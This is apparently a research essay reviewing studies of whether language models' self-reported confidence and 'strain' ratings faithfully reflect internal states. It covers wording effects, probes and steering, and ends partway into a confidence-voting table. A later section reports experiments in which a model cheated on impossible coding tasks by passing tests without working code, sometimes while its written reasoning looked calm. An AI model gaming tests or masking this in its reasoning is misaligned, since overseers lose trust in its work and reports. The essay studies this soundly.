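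They call the first of their measures robustness. For each question, they take the confidence scores from all the instructions that led to an equivalent answer and calculate the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Robustness is 1 minus the average spread:

robustness = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidence across instructions)

Suppose a model states 95% confidence under nine instructions and 85% under the tenth. The standard deviation is 0.03, so the robustness for that question is 0.97. Comparing only equivalent answers serves a similar purpose to fixing the reasoning in *Reasoning Shift*, since a different answer would justify a different confidence.

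Stability is the same calculation with the instruction held fixed. The model answers a question ten times with some randomness, and the measure looks at the spread of confidence across differently worded answers that mean the same thing. Sensitivity is about answers that mean different things. Xia and colleagues sort the ten answers into groups by meaning, take the largest and the smallest group, and calculate

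sensitivity = average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

where D is the average difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. If a model answers "Paris" eight times with 90% confidence and "Lyon" twice with 60%, sensitivity for that question is 0.30. If it states 90% every time, sensitivity is 0.

Stated confidence barely changed when the wording changed, scoring 0.98 or 0.99 for robustness on all four sets of questions and at least 0.98 for stability. It also barely changed when the answer changed, with sensitivity between 0.03 and 0.08. When one answer was right and the other wrong, sensitivity was 0.089, hardly more than the 0.084 for pairs that were both right or both wrong.

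That makes the high robustness less reassuring, because a model that always states 90% would have perfect robustness and stability. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question, and not the answer, still scored well on the usual measures, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It could help decide which questions to pass to a person, but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

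Changing how models were asked for their confidence had a much larger effect. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions, which asked for a probability, a certainty or a confidence, used different numerical scales, or offered phrases such as "Highly Likely". Average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the typical spread grew from 1.4 points out of 100 to 8.7. Some of this comes from converting phrases to numbers, because the strongest phrase counts as 95% and a model that would have written 100% can't match it. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent across these versions than larger ones.

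Large models can still be inconsistent, though, and averages hide some extreme swings in stated confidence. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer to a chemistry question under all ten instructions, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. GPT-4o's robustness to reworded instructions was 0.962, somewhat below the average for all the models.

These results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they seem to. If approval raised stated confidence by the same 3.8 points out of 100 for every answer, a pair of prompts with and without it would have a robustness of 0.98. Scores like those in *Calibration Is Not Enough* are therefore compatible with shifts of that size. The drop in correlation suggests that the remarks did not change confidence equally for every answer, so a question-by-question comparison might show lower robustness.

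### How large the shifts are

The effects below are on a common scale from 0 to 100. The figures for Shakespeare are approximate because they are based on the midpoints of the phrases.

| Change in wording | Source | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction to answer | Xia and colleagues | typical spread of 1.4 points |
| Reworded request for confidence | Xia and colleagues | typical spread of 8.7 points |
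| Criticism | Zhang and colleagues | up 1.8 points |
| Irrelevant remark | Zhang and colleagues | up 2.3 points |
| Approval | Zhang and colleagues | up 3.8 points |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, phrases | Rodionov and colleagues | up 3 to 4 points |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, numbers | Rodionov and colleagues | up less than 0.1 points |

So stated confidence also fails semantic invariance, but by less than the strain ratings did. The relief tool lowered strain by about 20% of the scale's range on average, while approval raised confidence by about 4%. But confidence started at an average of 8.43, so it could rise by at most 1.57, and approval raised it by about a quarter of that. Measured as a share of the possible change, the gap between approval and the relief tool is much smaller.

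The weaker correlation in Zhang and colleagues' work is a bigger problem for using these reports as evidence than the rise in the average. A constant 4 points is easy to subtract, but no single correction can restore differences between answers that the scores no longer reflect.

None of these tests used a frontier agent on a long task. The models answered self-contained questions, and the two experiments with irrelevant text used models of at most 32 billion parameters. After hours of work, an agent's context contains logs, error messages and abandoned attempts, often far more than 16,000 tokens of them. Qwen3-32B became more confident as the amount of irrelevant text increased, so the effect may be greatest in long runs. But an agent's logs are seldom as clearly irrelevant as the Shakespeare text, and a string of failed attempts should lower its confidence.

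## Is the report wrong, or did the wording change the state it reports?

Agents working on the impossible task reported less strain after using a tool that did nothing to help with it. Szeider gives two readings of this. In the first, which can be called the story reading, the model's state stayed the same and the model wrote a rating that fitted a story about relief, so the rating was unfaithful. In the second, the placebo reading, the soothing description changed the model's processing, and the model reported the change faithfully.

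The second name comes from Szeider's own comparison. A patient takes a sugar pill, expects it to help and reports less pain. We consider that report faithful, because the expectation changed what the patient feels. A tool that promises to restore equilibrium might affect a model in a similar way.

The comparison shows that a report can be accurate even when the treatment is a placebo, but it gives no reason to think that this happened to the agents. We already assume that patients' reports of pain mostly depend on their pain, but whether language models' reports depend in this way on the states they describe is disputed. People in experiments also give the answers they think someone wants. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi cite psychologist Martin Orne's 1962 work on how the demands of an experiment shape responses.

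Ratings alone can't show whether the report is wrong or the wording changed the state, because in either case we would expect them to fall after the tool is used and rise again as failures accumulate. Szeider's finding that the tool's description has more effect than its response doesn't settle this either, since placebos also work through what people are told about them. Other behaviour gives a hint at most. After the Shakespeare, Qwen3-32B stated more confidence and checked its work less, but a model that writes what fits a story can also act in a way that fits it.

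### Which part of the internal state?

A model computes every word from its internal activity, so a change in wording can only affect a rating by changing some of that activity. The story reading therefore can't mean that nothing changed inside the model. Martorell and Bianchi made this point in an earlier version of their paper. They wrote that it is trivial that outputs depend on internal activity, and that what matters is whether a rating of a particular state depends on the model's representation of that state.

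The disagreement is about whether the activity that changed is the activity the rating is supposed to describe. A strain rating is faithful only if something in the model can properly be called strain and the rating changes with it.

Researchers look for such a state with a probe, a direction in a model's internal activity that they find by training and use to measure the state. They can also steer the model by adding that direction to its activity, which changes the state and lets them observe the effect. If the probe's measure of strain fell after the relief tool but before the model began its rating, that would support the placebo reading. If it stayed level while the rating fell, that would support the story reading. Szeider could neither probe nor steer the four models because he reached them all through their companies' interfaces, which give outsiders only text.

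### A false statement that the model believed

A third possibility is that the agent believed false statements about the relief tool and concluded that its strain must be lower, much as a driver says the brakes are fine because a mechanic said so. According to its description, the tool "clears internal caches and resets the system to a neutral processing state", and when used it returned a message that the reset was complete. Both statements were false, but an agent has little means of checking them.

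Such a rating would be sincere but not faithful, because it would reflect what the model had been told about its state rather than the state itself. Correct information should fix a rating that rests on a false belief, whereas a model that is completing a story may continue the story even after being given that information.

Szeider's follow-up conditions don't isolate this possibility, because their neutral texts still claim a reset. The neutral response was "Processing state has been reset", and the neutral description offered to reset the processing state for "a fresh start". Only the status tool didn't claim a reset. The main comparison therefore changes both the soothing language and the false statement.

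The results give some evidence both ways. The plain description still presented the tool as a reset, but ratings from GPT-5.1 and Grok fell barely more than they did after the status tool. For those two models, a claimed reset was evidently not enough to lower ratings much further, though the plain description also didn't mention strain, so they had less reason to connect strain with the reset. Ratings from Opus and Gemini fell clearly under the same description.

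The instruction to ignore the framing is more telling, because it included the statement that such language "does not indicate any change to your processing state", which contradicts the tool. An agent that accepted this correction should have stopped lowering its ratings, but Gemini and Grok kept lowering theirs. Opus stopped using the tool, as one would expect of an agent that now thought it useless.

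A better test would compare two new tools. The first tool's text would claim a reset in dry technical language and say that resets lower strain. The second tool's text would contain kind words and no claims about the model's processing. If only the first tool lowered ratings, false belief would be the more likely explanation.

### Can models report their internal states at all?

The placebo reading requires a model to have some access to its own states. The best-known evidence for such access is *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study Anthropic first published in 2025. Conversation alone isn't enough to tell introspection from an invented account of it, so the researchers created a state whose content they already knew. They took the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as oceans, added it to the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed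 an injected thought.

Some models could sometimes notice the injection and name the concept. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that re-examines the finding in open models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did both on only about 20% of trials, even with the injection at the best place in the model and at the best strength.

A correct answer may therefore be evidence that a concept was injected, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing was. Even if a model never named a concept that wasn't there, its failure to name one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 (0.80 / 1.00), which barely lowers the odds of an injection. Nobody had placed a signal in the activity of Szeider's agents, and a state that arises during ordinary work may be harder to notice than an injected one.

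A model may also name the concept correctly without having observed anything about itself, because adding the ocean pattern to its activity tends to make it talk about oceans anyway. That tendency doesn't explain as well why a model would report that something is unusual.

Martorell and Bianchi describe several follow-ups from 2026, which found that models can detect an internal change without being able to identify it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection in a model's internal activity even when the model wrote that it had noticed nothing, so information can be present in a model but missing from its report. Rivera and Africa trained smaller models to detect such changes, which suggests the ability depends partly on training.

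Singh and colleagues were more sceptical. They matched several published results on introspection using classifiers that were given only the model's input. If a program can do as well as the model from the prompt alone, the model's self-report is no evidence of special access to its own state. The same objection applies to the strain ratings, because anyone who reads the relief tool's description can guess that the next rating will be lower.

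Konrad's experiment raises a similar doubt. The models' reports followed the worked examples in the prompt, even though the intervention on their activity stayed the same. These were counterfactual reports, which describe what an emotion-like state would be under a named intervention. The misleading examples came from the wrong source.

Suppose an intervention pushes a model towards calm, but all the examples in its prompt come from an intervention that pushes towards distress. If the model copies its examples, it will report distress. If the examples matched the current intervention, it would report calm and look accurate, whether it had read its own state or only copied. Konrad therefore argues that accuracy on a single prompt can't establish that a model has a mechanism for reporting its states, and that researchers should first vary the prompt while holding the intervention fixed.

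Konrad's result favours the story reading, because the reports changed while the known cause stayed the same. It doesn't rule out the placebo reading, because the model also processes the examples, which may have changed its internal state in ways the fixed intervention didn't undo. Only measuring that state could show whether they did.

### What happens inside when someone asks

Martorell and Bianchi took such measurements in eight open models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For the wellbeing probe, they had a model answer 20 neutral questions twice, once with instructions to be happy and once to be sad. They used the difference in the model's average activity between the two conditions to set the probe's direction.

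To check the probes, they steered models both ways along each probe's direction and had another model judge which of the two answers sounded, for example, happier or more interested. The judge chose correctly in 82% of pairs for the median probe and 63% for the worst. The probes therefore capture something that shows in the text, though it may be a writing style more than a state.

Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations with a program that played the user. After every reply, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation and asked in the copy, "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They never added the question or the rating to the original conversation.

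The researchers read the probes during the reply before the question, just before the model gave its rating, and at the start of the model's actual next message in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. The displacement is the difference between the last two readings, and it measures how far the question moved the state from where it would otherwise have been.

The median displacement was 3.1 standard deviations, which is very large compared with the normal variation between messages. This table gives averages over the eight models. The association is how many standard deviations the rating changes for each one-standard-deviation change in the matching probe.

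| State | Displacement by question about the state | Displacement by question about length | Association with probe before question | Association with probe after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A request to rate the length of the last reply shifted the probe readings just as far as a request to rate happiness, so the subject of the question can't be the main cause. The cause may be the format, since every question included an instruction to output only a number. To train the "bored" end of the interest probe, Martorell and Bianchi had instructed models to "keep responses minimal", and a single digit is a minimal response. Part of the shift, at least for interest, may therefore show that the model was about to write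 something short.

The averages also hide differences between models. The focus probe fell by 3.9 to 4.8 standard deviations in the three LLaMA models but rose by 3.8 in the largest Gemma.

Subtracting a fixed shift mostly doesn't recover the original state, because the rating question moved readings by different amounts. The reading at the start of one message correlated at 0.41 to 0.58 with the reading at the start of the next, but a reading taken after the rating question correlated with that next reading at only 0.00 to 0.17. A conversation's score after the question is therefore a poor guide to whether it would have scored high without the question.

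The ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. Where the link was positive and statistically significant, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and its reading after the question explained 13.6%. Over all 32 pairs of a model and a state, the figures were 1.0% and 8.4%, so even the later reading left more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

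Asking the model how it had felt "while writing your last response" raised the association with the earlier state by no more than 0.05. Over ten turns, ratings and probes moved in opposite directions for three of the four states. For example, reported wellbeing rose by 0.70 points on average while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations.

### What steering adds

A probe and a rating could correlate because both depend on the same text, so Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models. Steering along a probe moved the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite direction in two. On a scale from 0 to 9, ratings differed between the two steering directions by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for the other states.

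In LLaMA 3B, the researchers tested when steering affected the ratings. Steering only before the question changed ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity by at most 0.04 points, while steering from the question onwards changed them by 0.47, 0.64 and 1.36 points, respectively. Focus was a partial exception, changing by 0.81 points with steering only before the question and 1.86 with steering from the question onwards. Steering only the reply before the question still moved that reply's probe scores by 9 to 16 times their normal spread. The model can use its earlier activity in the conversation when it writes a rating, but in this test it mostly didn't.

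This is the study's clearest evidence that a rating can depend on internal activity and still fail to describe the model's state before the question. But it comes from one small model, and steering is a crude method. In LLaMA 1B, random directions moved some ratings by almost 4 points, and the probe's direction beat all 20 random ones only for wellbeing.

The ratings weren't specific to the state in the question either. The matching probe had the strongest association with a rating in 9 of 32 cases, and random matching would give 8. LLaMA 3B's focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. The models' ratings of the user's state also rose and fell with their ratings of themselves, with associations of 0.27 to 0.38. The associations were only slightly higher for questions about "the assistant", at 0.31 to 0.44. The models may have been rating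 the general mood of the conversation.

Across models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, neither the link with the state before the question nor the match between a rating and its own probe improved consistently with size. The models in Szeider's experiment are much larger, so these results can't show what they would do.

### An earlier version found the opposite

These conclusions come from the third version of *Don't Ask*, dated October 2026. Martorell and Bianchi first submitted the paper in March. An earlier version, which relied mainly on LLaMA 3B and 40 conversations, presented numeric ratings as a fairly good guide to internal states. It found correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the ratings and probe readings taken before the question. In the third version, the associations for the same model and the same four states are between 0.01 and 0.06, and none is statistically significant.

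The newer version uses 100 conversations for each model, 40 of them on topics chosen to evoke particular states. The probes now give less weight to parts of the activity that vary a lot, and the statistical model now removes trends over the course of a conversation, because such trends can make two unrelated quantities appear linked. The readings taken after the question and the steering applied at separate points also show how a rating can respond to steering without reflecting the earlier state.

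Removing the trends can't fully explain the difference between the versions. The earlier version also compared conversations at the same turn, which trends over turns can't affect, and found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn. The same comparison in the third version gives an average of 0.13 over all models and states. It is hard to tell which of the other changes lowered the correlations. The third version deserves more weight because it has far more data and better controls, but the result changed so much with the method that it may change again.

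### Strain and confidence may differ

The effect of asking raises a fourth possibility for the strain ratings, which is that the relief tool may have changed only the state the agents entered when they had to produce a number, and not their state while they worked. The ratings would then accurately report a state that existed only because the agents were asked about it. Szeider required a rating with every call in both conditions, so the request alone can't explain why ratings fell further after the relief tool than after the status tool. But the soothing words could have affected the agents' state at the moment of rating.

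Confidence reports may suffer less from this problem. Martorell and Bianchi cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it generates an answer and keeps it until someone asks. They also cite a study of stated and internal confidence by Zhang and colleagues, which found that removing the request for a confidence score barely changed the answer probabilities in models tuned to follow instructions. So the state that a confidence report should describe may exist before the question and change little when the question is asked. The evidence that ratings of wellbeing or focus miss the earlier state doesn't necessarily apply to statements like "I am 90% sure".

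### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have combined Szeider's tool with measurements of this kind. The experiment would need an open model, a probe for strain trained and checked on other tasks, and the same impossible submission task. The researchers would not ask the agent for ratings while it worked. They would insert calls to the relief tool or the status tool at random points to rule out regression to the mean.

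They would read the probe just after the tool's response, before anything in the context had asked for a rating. Then they would copy the conversation, ask for the rating in the copy and read the probe again as the model began its answer. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Strain probe before question | Strain probe at answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes what fits the story | no change | no change | falls |
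| The wording lowers strain during the work | falls | falls | falls |
| The model believes it has been reset | no change | no change | falls, unless a correction persuades it |
| The wording acts only when someone asks | no change | falls | falls |

The probe alone can't show whether the model is telling a story or holds a false belief, so some runs would need to include a credible message that the tool had reset nothing. More than one explanation could be true at once. Believing in the reset might make a model calmer, which would be the closest parallel to a placebo.

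A fall in the probe would not by itself establish the placebo reading. Martorell and Bianchi cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found that emotion probes follow the emotions of any character in a text, not just the model's. A strain probe might therefore fall just because the tool's text is about relief. To test this, a third tool could use the same soothing words about restoring a database server to equilibrium. If the probe fell as far after that, it would be following the topic of the text.

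Steering could then test whether the rating depends on the change. After the relief tool was used, the researchers would add the strain direction back until the probe's reading returned to its earlier level. If the rating returned too, and random directions of the same size didn't have that effect, the rating would depend on the state the probe measures. If the probe's reading had never changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent strain in a way the probe misses.

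## Can a report that wording shifts still be informative?

Szeider couldn't tell whether the relief tool had changed the agents' internal state or only their ratings, but argues that the practical conclusion is the same in both cases. The argument has five steps:

1. The agents' ratings fell after they used a tool that did nothing for the task.
2. Either their internal state stayed the same and the ratings were unfaithful, or the wording changed that state and the ratings faithfully reflected the change.
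3. Unfaithful ratings don't follow any real state.
4. Faithful ratings follow a state that irrelevant wording can change.
5. Therefore, in either case, reports that shift like this "cannot serve as evidence" about progress, competence or capability.

Szeider also states the conclusion more weakly, saying that such reports can't be "reliable indicators of task state" and that nobody should treat them as evidence "without robustness testing". Only step 5 requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

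Step 5 follows only if a report that responds to something irrelevant doesn't also respond to the task. Few instruments respond only to what they are meant to measure. A car's fuel gauge may read higher on a slope, but drivers still use it because filling the tank moves the needle much further than a slope does.

### What the experiment varied

Szeider's results show how much a change in wording shifts the ratings. They don't show how much the ratings respond to progress, because there were no successful runs to compare. The results would look the same whether the ratings respond to progress strongly, weakly or not at all.

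Average strain ratings rose over the session in all four models even without the relief tool, so something other than the tool also affected them. The rise could be a response to repeated failure, which would make the ratings somewhat informative about the task, or it could reflect only the length of the session. Every submission failed, so the number of failures and the length of the session increased together. An agent that reported slightly more strain every ten calls, whatever happened, would produce the same rise. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a task on which some submissions succeed, so that they could compare ratings at the same point in sessions with different numbers of failures.

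Jhaveri and colleagues' scripted conversations with Gemma come closer to this, because the neutral versions rule out conversation length as the cause of its frustration. But the user rejected Gemma's answers whether or not they were good, so Gemma was responding to being told that it had failed. That counts as a response to the task only when the feedback is accurate, as it was in Szeider's experiment.

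### A worked example

Suppose an agent sends a status message halfway through each task. In this invented example, when the wording in its context is plain, it writes "going well" in 80% of the tasks that are on track and 40% of those that are stuck. Soothing wording raises these figures to 95% and 75%. The table shows the likelihood ratio for "on track" when the agent writes "going well" and when it doesn't.

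| Wording in the context | "Going well" if on track | "Going well" if stuck | Ratio if it writes this | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Soothing | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Unknown, half of each | 0.875 | 0.575 | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| Plain if on track, soothing if stuck | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| The same, with a stronger soothing effect | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

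This agent clearly fails semantic invariance, since it reports that stuck tasks are going well nearly twice as often with soothing wording as with plain wording. Yet its report is still evidence. If half of all tasks are on track, a report of "going well" raises the chance that a task is on track from 50% to 67% with plain wording and to 56% with soothing wording. A reader who doesn't know which wording the agent had should put that chance at 60% if the two wordings are equally common.

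If each wording is as common in good runs as in bad ones, the likelihood ratio for a mixture of the two lies between their separate ratios. So if a report is evidence of success under both wordings, a shift between them that has nothing to do with the task can weaken that evidence but can't remove it. Soothing wording would remove it on its own only if the agent then wrote "going well" equally often whatever the state of the task, for example because it wrote that every time.

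A report can become nearly uninformative or misleading when the wording that shifts it is correlated with failure. In the fourth row, soothing text appears only when the agent is stuck, and "going well" raises the chance of success from 50% to just 52%. In the last row, soothing text has a stronger effect, so stuck agents write "going well" more often than successful ones, and the message lowers the chance of success to 48%. With the figures in that row, this reversal occurs whenever soothing text appears in more than 89% of stuck runs (0.40 + 0.45 × 0.89 = 0.80).

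A reader who can see the agent's whole context avoids this problem, because in the last two rows the soothing text alone shows that the agent is stuck. Someone who reads only the final message can't see that text.

A link between wording and failure is quite plausible. The description of Szeider's relief tool suggests using it "when you notice elevated processing strain", so when possible and impossible tasks are mixed, its soothing response would probably appear most in the runs that were going badly. Stuck agents also tend to accumulate more text. In the experiments by Rodionov and colleagues, long irrelevant text made one model more confident about identical reasoning and made other models less accurate. For example, the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. If both effects occurred in one model, pooling its short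 and long runs would show higher confidence alongside more errors, even if confidence separated good answers from bad ones within each group.

Soothing wording makes "going well" weaker evidence of success, but it makes the absence of "going well" stronger evidence of trouble (0.20 instead of 0.33 in the last column of the table). An agent that doesn't report good news even when the wording encourages it probably has a real problem.

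Something similar happens without any soothing text. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's open model Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. It approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A "yes" is therefore only 1.4 times as likely after a correct answer as after a wrong one, while a "no" is about 16 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a correct one. Since 75.5% of the answers were correct, a "yes" raises the chance that an answer is right to about 82% and a "no" lowers it to about 16%. The model leans heavily towards approval, but its rare objections are still strong evidence of an error.

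### The case for reports of changeable states

The worked example treats the wording as a source of error. A defender of self-reports can also argue that the shift the wording causes in a report may be informative.

A tired driver drinks coffee and then reports feeling more alert. Coffee doesn't change the road or the traffic, but if it makes drivers more alert, and alert drivers make fewer mistakes, the report is good evidence about how the rest of the journey will go. A passenger who ignored the report because coffee can change alertness would miss a real improvement.

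If the placebo reading is right, the same could be true of an agent. Suppose soothing text calms the model, a calm model works better, and its strain rating reflects how calm it is. The rating should then fall after the relief tool is used, because the agent's prospects on any feasible task have improved. On this view, step 4 doesn't support step 5, because a state that wording can change may also help cause success.

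This defence depends on two links, one from the state to the report and one from the state to the work. Both links may exist but be too weak to make the report informative. If the report is related to the work only through the state, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between report and work is the product of the correlations for the two links. Two correlations of 0.5 give 0.25, so the report would account for about 6% of the variation in the quality of the work. Martorell and Bianchi found that the state before the question explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Even if such a state completely determined how well a model worked, the rating would be almost no evidence about the quality of the work.

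If the report and the work are also linked in some way other than through the state, their correlations with the state may not show whether they are positively or negatively correlated with each other. A positive correlation between them is guaranteed only when the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. If the two are equal, each must exceed about 0.71.

### Does stated confidence reflect an earlier state?

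The first link has much better support for confidence than for wellbeing. In a Google DeepMind study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence before or after someone asks for it. They looked at the activity of Gemma 3 27B at the line break right after its answer. A language model processes text in order, so by then it has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating.

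Steering the activity at the line break changed the confidence that the model later stated, while steering at the next position had no effect. The researchers then took the activity at the line break from a question on which the model had low confidence and inserted it at the same place for a question on which it had high confidence. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused much less change, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

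This supports the idea that a model's stated confidence can faithfully report a state it was in before anyone asked. The answers were only a few words long, and in the main experiments the model could not reason before giving its rating. After the researchers scrambled the answer, restoring the activity at the line break brought back only part of the original confidence, so other processes also contribute.

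In other models, stated confidence can fail to reflect the information the model has about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, calls this a "readout failure". It cites results in which probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence on the same questions was close to chance. Such reports would be poor evidence even if changes in wording never affected them.

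### Do internal states affect the work?

A third paper from the same group most directly tests whether confidence affects what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four answer choices, and later added a fifth option to decline. They built a steering direction for Gemma 3 27B from questions on which it strongly preferred its best answer to declining and questions on which it hardly did. Then they steered the model both ways along that direction on 500 other questions.

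| Per 100 questions | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Answered correctly | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7 | 43.1 |

The push towards high confidence added about 30 correct answers and 29 wrong ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as expected if it was attempting questions it would otherwise have avoided. The state strongly affected which questions the model attempted, but there is no sign that it improved the answers.

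The size of the effect is also less surprising because the direction came from the gap between confidence in an answer and confidence in declining, so steering along it acts almost directly on the decision to decline. For the same reason, the statistical analysis that attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence deserves little weight. Its measure of that shift includes the model's confidence in declining, and the model mostly declines when that confidence is highest.

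The study's results on stated confidence are more useful. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model to rate their confidence in their answers before giving them the option to decline. In all four, the ratings helped predict which questions the model would later decline, even after accounting for the probabilities it assigned to its answers. But the ratings were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A low rating can therefore be good evidence that a model will decline a question, and weaker evidence that its answer is wrong.

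The study of error correction found a similar limit to what confidence reports cover. Among Gemma's wrong answers, stated confidence predicted fairly well which ones the model would recognise as wrong (an AUROC of 0.74, where the answer probabilities were no better than chance). When it recognised an error, it nearly always tried a different answer, but stated confidence didn't predict whether the new answer would be right. Even combined with the model's other outputs, it scored 0.475, slightly below chance, while a probe on the model's internal activity scored 0.614. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has some information about which errors it can fix but doesn't express it. That information would be useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent try again.

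### Desperation and cheating

Strain may affect work differently than confidence does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. They then used the model's internal activity on those stories to build a probe for each emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

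Some of the experiments used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, similar to Szeider's task, but the model could cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. In one, the model had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time, and it noticed that all the test lists had a property that allowed a shortcut. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, the reading on the "desperate" probe began low, rose after each failure, peaked while the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

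The fall at the end helps answer the question that Szeider's rising ratings left open. Session length can't explain the fall, because the session was still getting longer. In this example at least, the state seems to have responded to success and failure. But success here meant passing the tests, and the code still didn't work for other lists. A faithful report that the pressure had eased would have been evidence that the tests passed, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the function worked.

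Steering showed that the state also affects the work. Increasing "desperate" activity made the model cheat more often across a set of such tasks, and increasing "calm" activity made it cheat less. This is the best available evidence for the defence of strain ratings. If the relief tool had a similar calming effect, it might have made Szeider's agents less likely to cheat, and their lower ratings would have been relevant to how far to trust their work. Szeider's experiment couldn't show this because no submission, honest or not, could pass.

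The same research also shows how the defence can fail. In some of the runs with more "desperate" activity, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of the state that was affecting the work. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The probes tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that moment, so a rating at the end of a run may be weak evidence about the hours before it.

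There is also some doubt about what the probes measure. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the method with simple word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers and can't represent a situation. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion in a text, and they did only about one point worse when every text that named an emotion was removed. Identifying emotions in stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than the vocabulary associated with those emotions. This criticism doesn't apply to the steering results, since word vectors can't make a model cheat, but it does make it harder to say that "desperation" is the right name for what the researchers changed.

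### When irrelevant text affects the result

None of these steering experiments used wording to change the state, but Rodionov and colleagues did. Their results show that "irrelevant to the task" is ambiguous, because text can have no bearing on what the right answer is and still affect whether the model finds it. Shakespeare doesn't change the solution to a maths problem, but it did affect how often models solved the problems.

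Rodionov and colleagues also tested whether the Shakespeare text affected the quality of the models' checking. They took reasoning that models had written with the text present, added the line "Wait, let's check everything again." and let the models continue with or without the text in the context. Google's Gemma 4 31B got 68.3% of the problems right with the text and 71.8% without it. Qwen3.5-27B got 68.5% with it and 69.3% without. The reasoning up to the added line was identical in both conditions, so the irrelevant text seems to have made the checking itself less effective, at least in Gemma.

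In Qwen3-32B, the same kind of text raised stated confidence and reduced checking. This supports the claim that wording can change something that matters for the work, but it also makes reports harder to take at face value. If higher confidence leads a model to check less, a faithful report of high confidence could be evidence of worse work. Anyone defending such reports as informative therefore needs to show that wording has an effect and whether that effect makes the work better or worse.

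### Szeider's reply

Szeider accepts that the ratings may have been accurate if the wording changed the agents' internal state. But when irrelevant text can change that state, even an accurate rating of it isn't evidence about the task. The relief tool brought the agents no closer to a successful submission, even if it made them calmer.

This is convincing for progress. Whether the checkout fix works is a fact about the code, and an agent's calm is at most indirect evidence of it. But if success tends to calm an agent and failure to agitate it, as the falling "desperate" reading suggests, then calm is some evidence of success unless something else causes it more often. The relief tool adds another cause of calm, which weakens the inference as the worked example does.

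The reply is weaker for competence on a particular task, meaning the agent's chance of getting it right. That chance may depend on the agent's state while it works, in which case a report of that state is evidence about the chance. Szeider's experiment kept the chance at zero throughout, so it couldn't detect such a connection. For general capability, the reply looks stronger again. An agent's state during one session is weak evidence of its success rate over many tasks, just as a driver's alertness one morning is weak evidence of how well they drive in general.

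Neither the experiment nor the defence measures the likelihood ratio, so the experiment doesn't establish step 5 and the defence doesn't establish that strain ratings are useful. The weaker conclusion, that nobody should rely on such reports without testing them first, still holds despite all of these objections.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A simple way to test whether a report contains information about correctness is to use it and see whether the results improve. Zhang and colleagues did this in a small study with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, on the same eight tasks as in their main experiments. The model answered each question 16 times, and the answer with the most votes became the final one. In the first version, each answer counted as one vote. In the second, the model also described itself as "Very confident", "Moderately confident" or "Uncertain", and its answer counted as three,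 two or one votes respectively. In the third, it gave a score from 0 to 10, which set the number of votes for that answer.

| Votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All equal | 73.1% |
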